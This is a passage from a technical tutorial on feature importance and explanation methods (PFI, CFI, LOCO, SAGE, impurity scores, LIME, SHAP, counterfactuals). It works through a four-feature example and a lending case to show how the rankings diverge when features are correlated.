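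A score of 8 is surprisingly high, since the variance of the outcome is only 5.04. After the shuffle, the model does much worse than predicting the average for everyone would, because it still multiplies $x_1$ by 2 even though the values are now wrong. Burk and colleagues found something similar with boosted trees trained on these data, using $R^2$, the share of variance explained, to measure performance. Shuffling $x_1$ lowered $R^2$ by 1.62, although a perfect model only has an $R^2$ of 1. PFI therefore measures the damage from wrong values, which can be greater than the damage from not having the feature.

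PFI is useful for measuring how much one fitted model relies on a feature for its accuracy. The 0 for $x_2$ correctly indicates that the model does not rely on it, but this does not mean that $x_2$ carries no information about $Y$.

PFI can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a feature unrelated to the outcome appears relevant. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a model $f=x_1-x_2$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and neither is related to the outcome. The model always predicts 0 and has a loss of 1, the variance of the outcome. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match between the copies and raises the loss to 3, so $x_1$ gets a PFI of 2. In one of their simulations, a fitted linear model contained the terms $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$ for two nearly identical features that were independent of the outcome. The terms cancelled in the original data, but both features appeared relevant under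 PFI.

### Why shuffling makes a model extrapolate

In the four-feature data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 2 in about 0.16 percent of cases, but in about 16 percent after the analyst shuffles one of them. This does no harm in our example, because we assumed a model that is right everywhere, even for combinations that never occur. A fitted model's predictions for such combinations can be badly wrong, and these errors also distort partial dependence curves. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. After shuffling pregnancy, the analyst evaluates predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

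Suppose a random forest is trained on an outcome that is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ is irrelevant but strongly correlated with $x_1$. In the training cases, the two features are about equal. Shuffling $x_2$ creates cases unlike these, such as one with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. Each tree still assigns this case to a leaf of training cases in which the features are about equal. In some trees, the leaf holds cases with a high $x_1$, and the prediction is about right. In others, a split on $x_2$ leads to a leaf with low values of both features, and the prediction is much too low. The forest averages these predictions, so its loss rises and $x_2$ gets a positive score.

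Neural networks, by contrast, make predictions that vary widely from one trained network to the next where the feature space has no data, and this variation also raises the loss after shuffling.

Hooker and Mentch measured how much this affects rankings in a simulation with ten features and a linear outcome. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions agreed on the ranking. With the pair correlated, PFI for the forests and networks ranked the pair above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regressions still gave the correct order. More training data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but not when it was strong.

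The positive PFI score correctly describes the function, since the forest's predictions do change with $x_2$ in the corners. But an analyst who wants to know what makes the forest accurate on real cases has no reason to care about the corners. Hooker and Mentch recommend against permutation for flexible models with correlated features. The alternatives all require more computation, either to learn how the features depend on one another or to retrain the model.

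### Drawing replacements that fit the other features

Conditional feature importance (CFI) uses the same formula as PFI but draws the replacement from the distribution of the feature given all the others:

$$\tilde X_j\sim P(X_j\mid X_{-j})$$

The replacement contains no information about the outcome beyond what the other features give, but it is still plausible, because a case with a high $x_2$ will usually get a high replacement for $x_1$.

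To draw replacements, the analyst needs a second model that predicts the feature from the others. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) describes a simple way to do this. The analyst fits a regression of $x_1$ on the other features, which in our example predicts $0.8x_2$ and leaves errors with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. She then adds the error from a randomly chosen case to each prediction. This works if the errors are independent of the other features, as they are for normally distributed data.

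The original $x_1$ and its replacement now share the predictable part $0.8x_2$ and differ only in their errors, so

$$\mathrm{CFI}_1=4\cdot(0.36+0.36)=2.88$$

Nothing predicts $x_3$, so its score is still 2. The model ignores the other two features, which again score 0.

CFI depends heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the errors would have a variance of only 0.19, and $x_1$ would score 8 · 0.19 = 1.52. Then $x_3$ would rank first with its score of 2, although neither the model nor the formula for $Y$ would have changed. The ranking switches at a correlation of about 0.87, while PFI stays at 8 and 2 throughout. If another feature is an exact copy, the replacement equals the original and CFI is 0, however much the model uses the feature. A low CFI can therefore mean that the feature is useless or that another feature contains nearly the same information.

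The second model can also be wrong. Burk and colleagues list several ways to build it. A Gaussian sampler is fast but assumes normally distributed features, while methods based on trees or forests can handle categories but are slower. They compared two software packages on bicycle rental data and got different CFI scores for the year and for whether it was a working day. Both packages used Gaussian samplers on categories coded as numbers, which isn't appropriate, and they probably implemented the sampler slightly differently.

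*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) generalises both measures. To compute relative feature importance (RFI), the analyst chooses a set of features $G$ and draws each replacement from $P(X_j\mid X_G)$. RFI is the same as PFI when $G$ is empty and the same as CFI when $G$ contains all the other features. In our example, $x_1$ scores 8 relative to $x_3$, which carries no information about it, and 2.88 relative to $x_2$. The set can even include variables that were not available when the model was trained. A doctor could use RFI to see how much of a scan's importance remains when the replacement values are drawn conditional on the results of two cheap blood tests.

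### Retraining without the feature

The methods so far give the model false values. Another option is to train a new model that never had the feature, and see how much worse it predicts. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced this as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), "covariate" being another word for feature:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=\mathbb E\big[L(Y,\hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb E\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big]$$

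where $\hat f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$. The analyst removes the column from the training data, trains again with the same settings and compares the two models' losses on test data.

Without $x_1$, the best prediction is $1.6x_2+x_3$, because $0.8x_2$ is the best guess for $x_1$. The resulting error is $2(x_1-0.8x_2)$, which has a variance of 4 · 0.36, so $x_1$ has a LOCO of 1.44. Without $x_3$, the new model loses a term with variance 1 that the other features can't help predict, so $x_3$ has a LOCO of 1. Removing $x_2$ or $x_4$ doesn't increase the error, so both have a LOCO of 0.

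Each LOCO score is exactly half the CFI score. Without $x_1$, the new model is wrong by the unpredictable part of $x_1$, whereas the replacement used for CFI introduces a second, independent error of the same size. At a correlation of 0.9, LOCO also puts $x_3$ first, by 1 to 0.76. Du and colleagues prove that this relationship isn't limited to linear models. With squared error, and if the models are the true average outcomes given their features, LOCO and half the CFI both equal

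$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb E[Y\mid X]\mid X_{-j})\big]$$

This is how much the best prediction still varies, on average, once the other features are fixed. With fitted models, the two measures can diverge because CFI describes the original model, while LOCO also depends on what the model retrained without the feature learns.

LOCO has a clear practical meaning, because a hospital that stopped measuring a marker would also retrain its model without it. It requires one extra round of training per feature, or several if training involves chance. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) also gives it a meaning that doesn't depend on the learner. If we replace both models with the best possible ones, the difference in loss is a property of the data-generating process. However, the scores depend on how the analyst summarises the losses. *Shapley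 Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) notes that the original LOCO proposal allows medians, which can't be compared with average increases in loss.

Redundant features are a problem for LOCO as well as for CFI. Removing one pixel from images of handwritten digits makes almost no difference to a retrained model, so the scores mostly reflect noise from training. Raskutti and colleagues saw the same problem in simulated data with pairs of nearly identical features. Dropping one member of a pair hardly changed the loss, so useful features scored about as low as irrelevant ones.

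Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this correlation distortion. They acknowledge that a score of 0 for a duplicated feature is technically correct, since we can drop the feature without losing accuracy, but they expect users to conclude that the feature has no effect. To correct for this, they divide LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In our example, this gives 1.44/0.36 = 4 for $x_1$ and 1/1 = 1 for $x_3$, which are the squared coefficients. For an exact copy, however, it would mean dividing 0 by 0. They also consider measures that remove the effect of correlation altogether, but these are harder to estimate and can be badly biased where data are sparse. They call this trade-off a "Faustian bargain" and settle for the modified LOCO.

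Hooker and Mentch describe a variant in which the analyst shuffles the column instead of dropping it, then retrains the model. The new model has the same number of features as the old one, which makes the comparison fairer. In their application to hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important under the usual permutation measure for random forests but quite unimportant after retraining. This is probably because the dataset also includes a "feels-like" temperature, which the retrained forest could use instead.

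One can also train a model on a single feature and measure how much it improves on predicting the average. This score is called leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI). In our example, $x_1$ alone reduces the loss by 4, $x_3$ alone reduces it by 1, and $x_4$ doesn't reduce it. The best prediction from $x_2$ alone is $1.6x_2$, which reduces the loss by 1.6² = 2.56, so $x_2$ ranks second. These models take little compute to train, but the scores ignore interactions between features, so both coins in the XOR example would score 0. The scores also count shared information more than once, so the four add up to 7.56 even though all the features together reduce the loss by only 5.

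### Averaging over subsets with Shapley values

LOCO measures what a feature adds when all the others are already available, and LOCI measures what it adds when none of them are. For $x_2$, LOCO is 0 and LOCI is 2.56. It is also legitimate to measure what a feature adds to any other subset of the remaining features.

The Shapley value averages over all of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a total together and have to divide it. Let $v(S)$ be the amount that the players in $S$ can earn by themselves. With $d$ players, the share of player $j$ is

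$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

To interpret the weights, suppose the players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which the total rises when they enter. The Shapley value is the average amount a player receives over all possible orders.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the total, $v(\{1,\dots,d\})-v(\varnothing)$. *Symmetry* means that two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares. The *dummy* axiom says that a player who never adds anything gets 0. *Linearity* means that if we add two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

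Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply this rule to a model's predictive performance. In their method, SAGE, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is how much the features in $S$ improve on the average prediction:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[L(Y,f_\varnothing)\big]-\mathbb E\big[L(Y,f_S(X_S))\big],\qquad f_S(x_S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

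The restricted model $f_S$ averages the original model's predictions over the missing features, given the known ones, so there is no retraining.

In our example, $x_1$ alone is worth 4, $x_2$ alone is worth 2.56, and the two together are worth 4. In half of all orders, $x_1$ enters before $x_2$ and adds 4. In the other half, $x_2$ has already contributed 2.56, so $x_1$ adds only 1.44:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(4+1.44)=2.72,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2.56+0)=1.28$$

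$x_3$ adds 1 whenever it enters, and $x_4$ adds nothing. The scores sum to 5, the model's entire improvement over the average prediction. SAGE ranks $x_2$ second, ahead of $x_3$, even though the model never uses $x_2$. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that unused features can get positive scores, and say this may be desirable in some cases.

Exact computation requires evaluating all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which is over a million subsets for 20 features. The software instead samples random orders, adds the features one at a time, and stops when the estimates are precise enough. Each step needs many predictions to average over the features not yet added. Even so, computing Shapley values for each prediction's loss and then averaging them took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations in the reported experiments.

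The definition of SAGE fills in missing features using their distribution given the known ones. This distribution is hard to estimate, so the algorithm by Covert and colleagues draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. This creates the same unrealistic combinations as PFI and also changes the scores. If we know only $x_2$ and fill in $x_1$ at random, the average prediction is always 0, so $x_2$ gets a score of 0. The scores become 4, 0, 1 and 0, which are half the PFI scores. This version is called marginal SAGE, and the original definition is called conditional SAGE. Reported SAGE values are ambiguous unless the analyst names the version, because $x_2$ ranks second in conditional SAGE but joint last in marginal SAGE.

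Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that the Shapley axioms make sense for features. Most subsets of features give poor models that nobody would use, so it is unclear why a score should depend on them. The efficiency axiom requires the scores to add up, but when features interact there may be no sensible way to divide their joint contribution. A LOCO of 7.2 means that the loss rises by 7.2 without the feature, while a Shapley value of 7.2 has no such plain meaning. They conclude that Shapley values take much more computation than LOCO and add little to it.

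They also reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlation. Suppose our dataset had ten exact copies of $x_1$. Each would get a Shapley value of 4/10 = 0.4, and $x_3$ would rank first with 1, although the information in the copies is worth four times as much. LOCO does even worse, since it gives all ten copies 0.

Whether the 1.28 for $x_2$ is a flaw depends on what the ranking is for. Du and colleagues distinguish feature selection, where shared information is redundant, from attribution, which describes which measurements carry the signal. An analyst deciding what to measure next year should give $x_2$ a 0, but that score would be misleading if she wanted to monitor every input that carries information about the outcome. Du and colleagues designed their own measure, disentangled feature importance, for attribution. It transforms the features into independent ones, scores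 those, and passes the scores back to the original features. For our example, it gives 2.72 and 1.28, the same scores as conditional SAGE, without averaging over subsets.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by training models on several thousand subsets of features from each of five datasets. If the scores are good, the total score of the features in a subset should predict how well the model trained on them performs. On bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE, 0.992 for PFI and 0.978 for dropping one feature at a time. On data about breast cancer types, it was 0.86 for both SAGE and PFI but −0.04 for dropping features. The test suits SAGE, because Shapley values are by construction a kind of best additive approximation to $v$. Even so, PFI did almost as well, and it requires far less computation.

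SAGE values can also help engineers monitor a model. When Covert and colleagues corrupted the bank data by shifting every month by one, the model's accuracy fell, and so did the SAGE value of the month. An engineer who compared the scores before and after the change would have seen which feature to check.

### How the rankings compare

The table lists the scores for the exact model. The last two columns show the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ when their correlation is 0.9 instead of 0.8. The scores for the other two features don't change.

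| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_1$ at 0.9 | $x_2$ at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| CFI | 2.88 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.52 | 0 |
| LOCO | 1.44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| One feature alone (LOCI) | 4 | 2.56 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.24 |
| Conditional SAGE | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1 | 0 | 2.38 | 1.62 |
| Marginal SAGE | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

We calculated every score exactly, so none of these differences comes from estimation error. The sizes of the scores can't be compared between rows, since a PFI of 2 and a LOCO of 1 for $x_3$ reflect the same fact.

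In practice, an analyst has a fitted model instead of the exact one. Burk and colleagues trained a random forest on simulated data from this setup and computed PFI on held-out cases. The scores were about 6.67, 0.15, 1.82 and 0.00002 for $x_1$ to $x_4$. The two features that matter rank the same as in the exact model, but $x_1$ scores lower, and $x_2$ no longer scores 0. A forest predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar cases, which flattens its predictions at the extremes. Some of its trees also split on $x_2$, which is a fairly good stand-in for $x_1$. This reliance on $x_2$ and the extrapolation problem both contribute to the score for $x_2$, and PFI can't separate their contributions.

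For CFI, they used replacements called knockoffs and got about 3.06, 0.004, 1.87 and 0.0001. The score for $x_2$ has fallen almost to zero, as it should. The score for $x_1$ is a little higher than the 2.88 we calculated, but this isn't necessarily an error, because knockoffs have to do more than fit the other features. As Raskutti and colleagues explain, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged. A knockoff can therefore be slightly further from the original value than an ordinary conditional draw. With the exact model, a standard construction would give $x_1$ a score of 3.2.

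Ewald and colleagues found such a disagreement on real data when they trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals. The model explained 90 percent of the variance on test data. PFI and LOCO both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders. We should expect this because weather, season and temperature are related to one another, and LOCO penalises redundancy while PFI ignores it.

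### Impurity scores from tree models

Many analysts never choose a measure at all, because software for random forests often reports impurity importance automatically. It comes from the training process. Each split in a tree divides a group of cases into two groups that are more alike in their outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual measure of how mixed a group is, or its impurity, is the Gini index $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "yes" cases. For a numerical outcome, it is the variance. The importance of a feature is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits that use it, weighted by the number of cases and averaged over the trees:

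$$\mathrm{MDI}_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{\substack{\text{splits } s \text{ in tree } t\\ \text{that use feature } j}}\frac{n_s}{n}\,\Delta_s$$

$T$ is the number of trees, $n_s$ is the number of cases that reach split $s$, and $\Delta_s$ is the drop in impurity there. The score is also known as Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity (MDI). It requires no extra computation, because the algorithm already calculates these drops to decide where to split.

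Scoring features by how well their splits separate the outcomes can give equally important features different scores. Suppose a decision tree predicts whether two coins landed differently (the XOR function). Splitting on the first coin doesn't help, since both groups still have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. Splitting each group on the second coin then separates the outcomes perfectly. The second coin gets all the credit, although the two coins have identical roles. If the tree had split on the second coin first, the scores would be reversed.

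Raskutti and colleagues conclude that impurity importance doesn't target any single notion of relevance. In their example, the outcome equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. The two features produce equally good splits, so the algorithm has to break the tie. In a forest, both end up with positive scores, and the split of credit between them depends on the software.

The same applies to our four-feature example, which is why the table has no row for impurity. Random forests usually consider only a random selection of features at each split. When the selection includes $x_2$ but not $x_1$, the tree will probably split on $x_2$, whose score will then include information that both features carry. The score for $x_2$ therefore depends on how many features the analyst makes available at each split, as well as on the data.

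Impurity importance is also biased towards features with many possible split points, as Hooker and Mentch note. A patient's exact weight gives the algorithm far more chances than a yes-or-no question does to find a split that happens to fit the training data. It makes sense to use these scores for a quick look while developing a model, but not to report them as a finding.

### Choosing a measure

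PFI is a sensible start for someone debugging a finished model, because it takes little compute and describes that model. If some features are strongly correlated, it is worth computing CFI as well and comparing the two. In our example, $x_3$ has the same score under both measures, while $x_1$ drops from 8 to 2.88. For a linear model, the ratio of CFI to PFI is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, which is 0.36 for $x_1$. A large drop therefore means that the other features can predict much of the feature's variance, and that much of its PFI may come from unrealistic cases.

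LOCO is the natural choice for deciding whether to stop collecting a feature, because the organisation would retrain its model without that feature anyway. If retraining takes too much computation, CFI can substitute for it, provided the model is good and the analyst can model the feature from the others. Ewald and colleagues say it is unclear which works better in practice. The choice may depend on whether the outcome or the feature is easier to predict.

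To find out whether two blood tests could replace a scan, she can compare a model trained on the tests with one trained on the tests and the scan. This is more direct than RFI, which evaluates a model trained on all the features. If she only wants to know whether a feature by itself is associated with the outcome, she can use a measure of association such as mutual information, or a model with only that feature, instead of explaining a complex model.

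SAGE makes sense when the aim is to divide the model's whole performance among the features and it is acceptable for redundant features to share the credit. The conditional version is closer to that aim. The marginal version is easier to compute but should be interpreted much like PFI. Shapley values are a poor basis for choosing which features to drop. In our example, an analyst who kept only the top two features by conditional SAGE would choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ and get a loss of 1.04, whereas keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ would give a loss of 0.04.

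Available software limits the choice of method more than it should. In their survey, Burk and colleagues found PFI in most packages for the statistical programming language R and in Python's scikit-learn. Their own R package, xplainfi, covers PFI, CFI, RFI, LOCO and both versions of SAGE. The only other R package they list with LOCO is vimp. In Python, fippy covers PFI, CFI, RFI and both versions of SAGE, and the sage package computes marginal SAGE unless the user supplies an additional model.

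When features are strongly correlated, it often helps to shuffle, replace or remove them as a group instead of scoring each one separately. Removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together raises the loss by 4, compared with 1 for $x_3$, whether the correlation is 0.8, 0.9 or 1. Ten copies of $x_1$ would also have a joint score of 4. Hooker and Mentch call removing pairs of features together the most reliable check they know for importance hidden by correlation, and point out that no set of individual scores contains this information.

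The analyst still has to decide which features to group together. She might group those that measure the same thing, such as all the weather readings, or use an algorithm to cluster correlated features. *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (Lee, Sood and Craven, 2018) uses a hierarchy of groups instead of a single grouping. It studies a model that predicts asthma attacks from medical records, where thousands of features stand for specific diagnoses. The standard medical codes already arrange these diagnoses in a tree. For example, acute oesophagitis belongs to oesophagitis, which belongs to diseases of the oesophagus.

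Their method starts at the top of the tree and erases all the diagnoses in a group from the patients' records. If this reliably raises the model's loss, the method tests the smaller groups within that group. Otherwise it stops there. It thus finds the smallest groups, or single features, that can be shown to matter with the available data. A specific diagnosis may be too rare, or too easily replaced by a related one, to have a detectable effect by itself, even though the model clearly relies on its group.

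## Ranking the reasons behind a single prediction

Explaining why a lender refused one particular applicant requires feature scores for her own prediction, not a ranking for the whole dataset. Analysts usually compute these scores with LIME or SHAP.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME is based on the idea that a simple linear model may describe an opaque model well near a single case, even if no linear model does so everywhere.

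One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain its output for one post, LIME deletes random selections of words from the post, perhaps 5,000 times, and runs every shortened version through the classifier. Versions that are closer to the original get more weight:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the original $x$ and the altered version $z$, and the analyst chooses the width $\sigma$. LIME then fits a linear model $g$ to the classifier's outputs by minimising

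$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ records which words are still present. Only a few words, say six, may have a weight other than zero, and these weights are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of the picture instead of deleting words.

The newsgroup classifier correctly classified 94 percent of the held-out posts. But for the post that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A classifier that relies on such words would do badly on posts from other sources.

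LIME has several weaknesses. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no set of weights describes it faithfully, although the analyst can measure and report the error on the altered versions. Some behaviour doesn't fit the format. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why. The random sampling also adds uncertainty to the weights, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

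The choice of neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. Suppose a model has one feature, $f(x)=x^3-3x$, and the case to be explained is at $x=0$. If the samples around it follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best-fitting line has a slope of $3s^2-3$. The slope is −2.25 for $s=0.5$ and 9 for $s=2$, so increasing the feature lowers the fitted prediction in the narrow neighbourhood and raises it in the wide one. Both results are correct, and the analyst must decide which neighbourhood is relevant to the applicant.

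### SHAP: dividing up one prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction, whereas SAGE divides the model's performance among its features.

Like SAGE, SHAP adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. In SHAP, the contribution is the change in the expected prediction once the applicant's value for that feature is known. The SHAP values always add up to her prediction minus the average prediction.

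Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are again the only additive scores with certain desirable properties. One of these, which they call consistency, is that a feature's score can't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. LIME with its usual weights doesn't guarantee these properties, but a different choice of weights turns it into a way of computing SHAP values. With $M$ features, a set of $s$ known features gets the weight

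$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four features, this weight is 1/4 for each set of one or three features and 1/8 for each set of two. Lundberg and Lee call this method Kernel SHAP. It can estimate the scores from a sample of the $2^M$ sets.

LIME and SHAP also differ in which group they compare the case with. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the example of a driver's predicted probability of crashing her car. SHAP explains why her probability differs from the average for everyone with a licence, while LIME explains why it differs from the average for drivers similar to her. If those similar drivers are all young, her age could have a large SHAP value but hardly any weight in LIME.

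### Filling in the missing features

SHAP has to fill in the features that it hasn't yet revealed, which involves the same choice as in SAGE. *Interventional* SHAP, like marginal SAGE, ignores the known features when it draws the missing ones. *Conditional* SHAP, also called observational, draws values that fit the known ones. If $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ the set of missing ones, the expected predictions are

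$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The choice can reverse the order of the reasons.

Suppose a lender computes an applicant's risk score with the model from the previous section, $f=2x_1+x_3$. Let $x_1$ be her debt, $x_2$ her number of credit cards and $x_3$ her recent missed payments. The features are distributed as before, with means of 0 and a correlation of 0.8 between debt and cards. The applicant has $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$ and $x_3=1.5$, so her score is 3.5, while the average score is 0.

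Missed payments add 1.5 whenever SHAP reveals them, in either version. For the other two features, the expected predictions (with missed payments still unknown) are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 2 | 2 |
| Cards | 0 | 3.2 |
| Debt and cards | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only when we know the number of cards but not the debt. Interventional SHAP still uses the average debt. Conditional SHAP uses the expected debt for someone with that many cards, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which gives an expected score of 3.2.

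Debt comes before cards in half of all orders and after them in the other half. Interventional SHAP gives debt 2 either way, and cards 0. Under conditional SHAP, the scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-3.2)=0.4,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(3.2-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=1.6$$

Interventional SHAP gives debt a score of 2, missed payments 1.5 and the number of cards 0, while conditional SHAP gives the number of cards 1.6, missed payments 1.5 and debt 0.4. Both sets of scores add up to 3.5, but the order is reversed. The main reason for the refusal is debt according to interventional SHAP and the number of cards according to conditional SHAP, even though the lender's model doesn't use the number of cards. Debt gets a low conditional score because, although high, it is lower than we would expect for someone with so many cards.

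### Who defends which version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, but computing it requires a model of how the features depend on one another. As a shortcut, they treated the features as independent, which gives interventional values. Others then disagreed about whether the definition or the shortcut was right.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the shortcut with a causal argument. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the world. If we set one input by hand, the others don't change, so the missing ones should keep their ordinary distribution. We don't need to know how debt affects the number of cards to make this argument. Janzing and colleagues worried that people would try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional formula more accurately, and would end up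 giving credit to features that the model ignores.

Aas and colleagues did this because they want $v(S)$ to be the best guess of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in $S$, and a good guess uses the correlations. They argue that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations when features are correlated, even for a linear model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds to their case by arguing that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that never occur and can produce implausibly large scores. As with shuffling, this can be a problem for a forest or a neural network but not for the exact model in our example.

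Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score. Then they set the top-ranked features to their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking, but it had to. For a linear model, as with temperature in the bicycle regression, the interventional score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, and setting the feature to its average changes the prediction by exactly that amount. The experiment therefore illustrates what interventional SHAP measures rather than testing it.

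Chen and colleagues illustrated conditional SHAP with data on the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of these genes and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that drops most features. When they ranked the genes by the average size of their scores, conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, but conditional SHAP spreads the credit over the whole group. They got a similar benefit by keeping interventional SHAP and switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, so a biologist could change the model instead of the explanation method.

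Conditional SHAP might also help to detect discrimination. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from a survey of 25,535 people. Conditional SHAP gave body mass index a score even though they had left it out of the model, because the model used waist circumference and other correlated features. A lender's model could depend on race in the same indirect way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood in place of race, as a case where such indirect influence is worth finding. Checking which features are correlated with race would also reveal this influence.

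For an applicant who asks why a lender's model refused her, interventional SHAP seems clearly better than conditional SHAP, because it never attributes the refusal to a feature that the model ignores. Conditional SHAP measures how much each fact would help someone guess the model's prediction. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers one compromise, which restricts the interventional calculation to realistic inputs.

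### What would have to change

The applicant may care less about why her score is high than about how to get the loan. That question calls for a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues define one version as the closest case that gets a different decision:

$$\underset{z:\,f(z)\neq f(x)}{\arg\min}\ \lVert x-z\rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the decision (approve or refuse) and the distance is the sum of the changes to all features.

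Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a risk score above 3. Our applicant, who scores 3.5, could get approval by lowering her debt by 0.25 or her missed payments by 0.5. The smaller change is to her debt, which also has the highest interventional SHAP value.

The two methods can rank the reasons differently. Suppose another applicant has a debt of 0.5 and missed payments of 2.2, which give her a score of 3.2. Her SHAP values are 1 for debt and 2.2 for missed payments, so missed payments are the main reason for her high score. But she could get approved by lowering her debt by 0.1, compared with 0.2 for missed payments. The rankings differ because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with the nearest applicant who would be approved.

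Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how we measure distance. One standard deviation of debt may be much harder to change than one standard deviation of missed payments, and nobody can change their age or undo a past default. A lender therefore has to decide which changes to allow and how difficult to rate each one. The same person can also have several counterfactuals, and a lender that reports only one may leave out an easier option. A change that alters the model's decision doesn't necessarily make anyone more likely to repay.

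### An impossibility theorem

People often read SHAP values as if they were counterfactuals. They take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would raise the prediction, and a score of zero to mean that changing income would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit.

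Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such conclusions can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

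The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the comparison data must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with a range of piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

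Now suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near her case, for example that raising a feature raises the prediction or that it lowers it. She can use any rule she likes, as long as it depends only on the scores. Let specificity be the probability that she correctly accepts the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability that she correctly rejects it, each for the least favourable model. Then

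$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, so she already reaches this limit.

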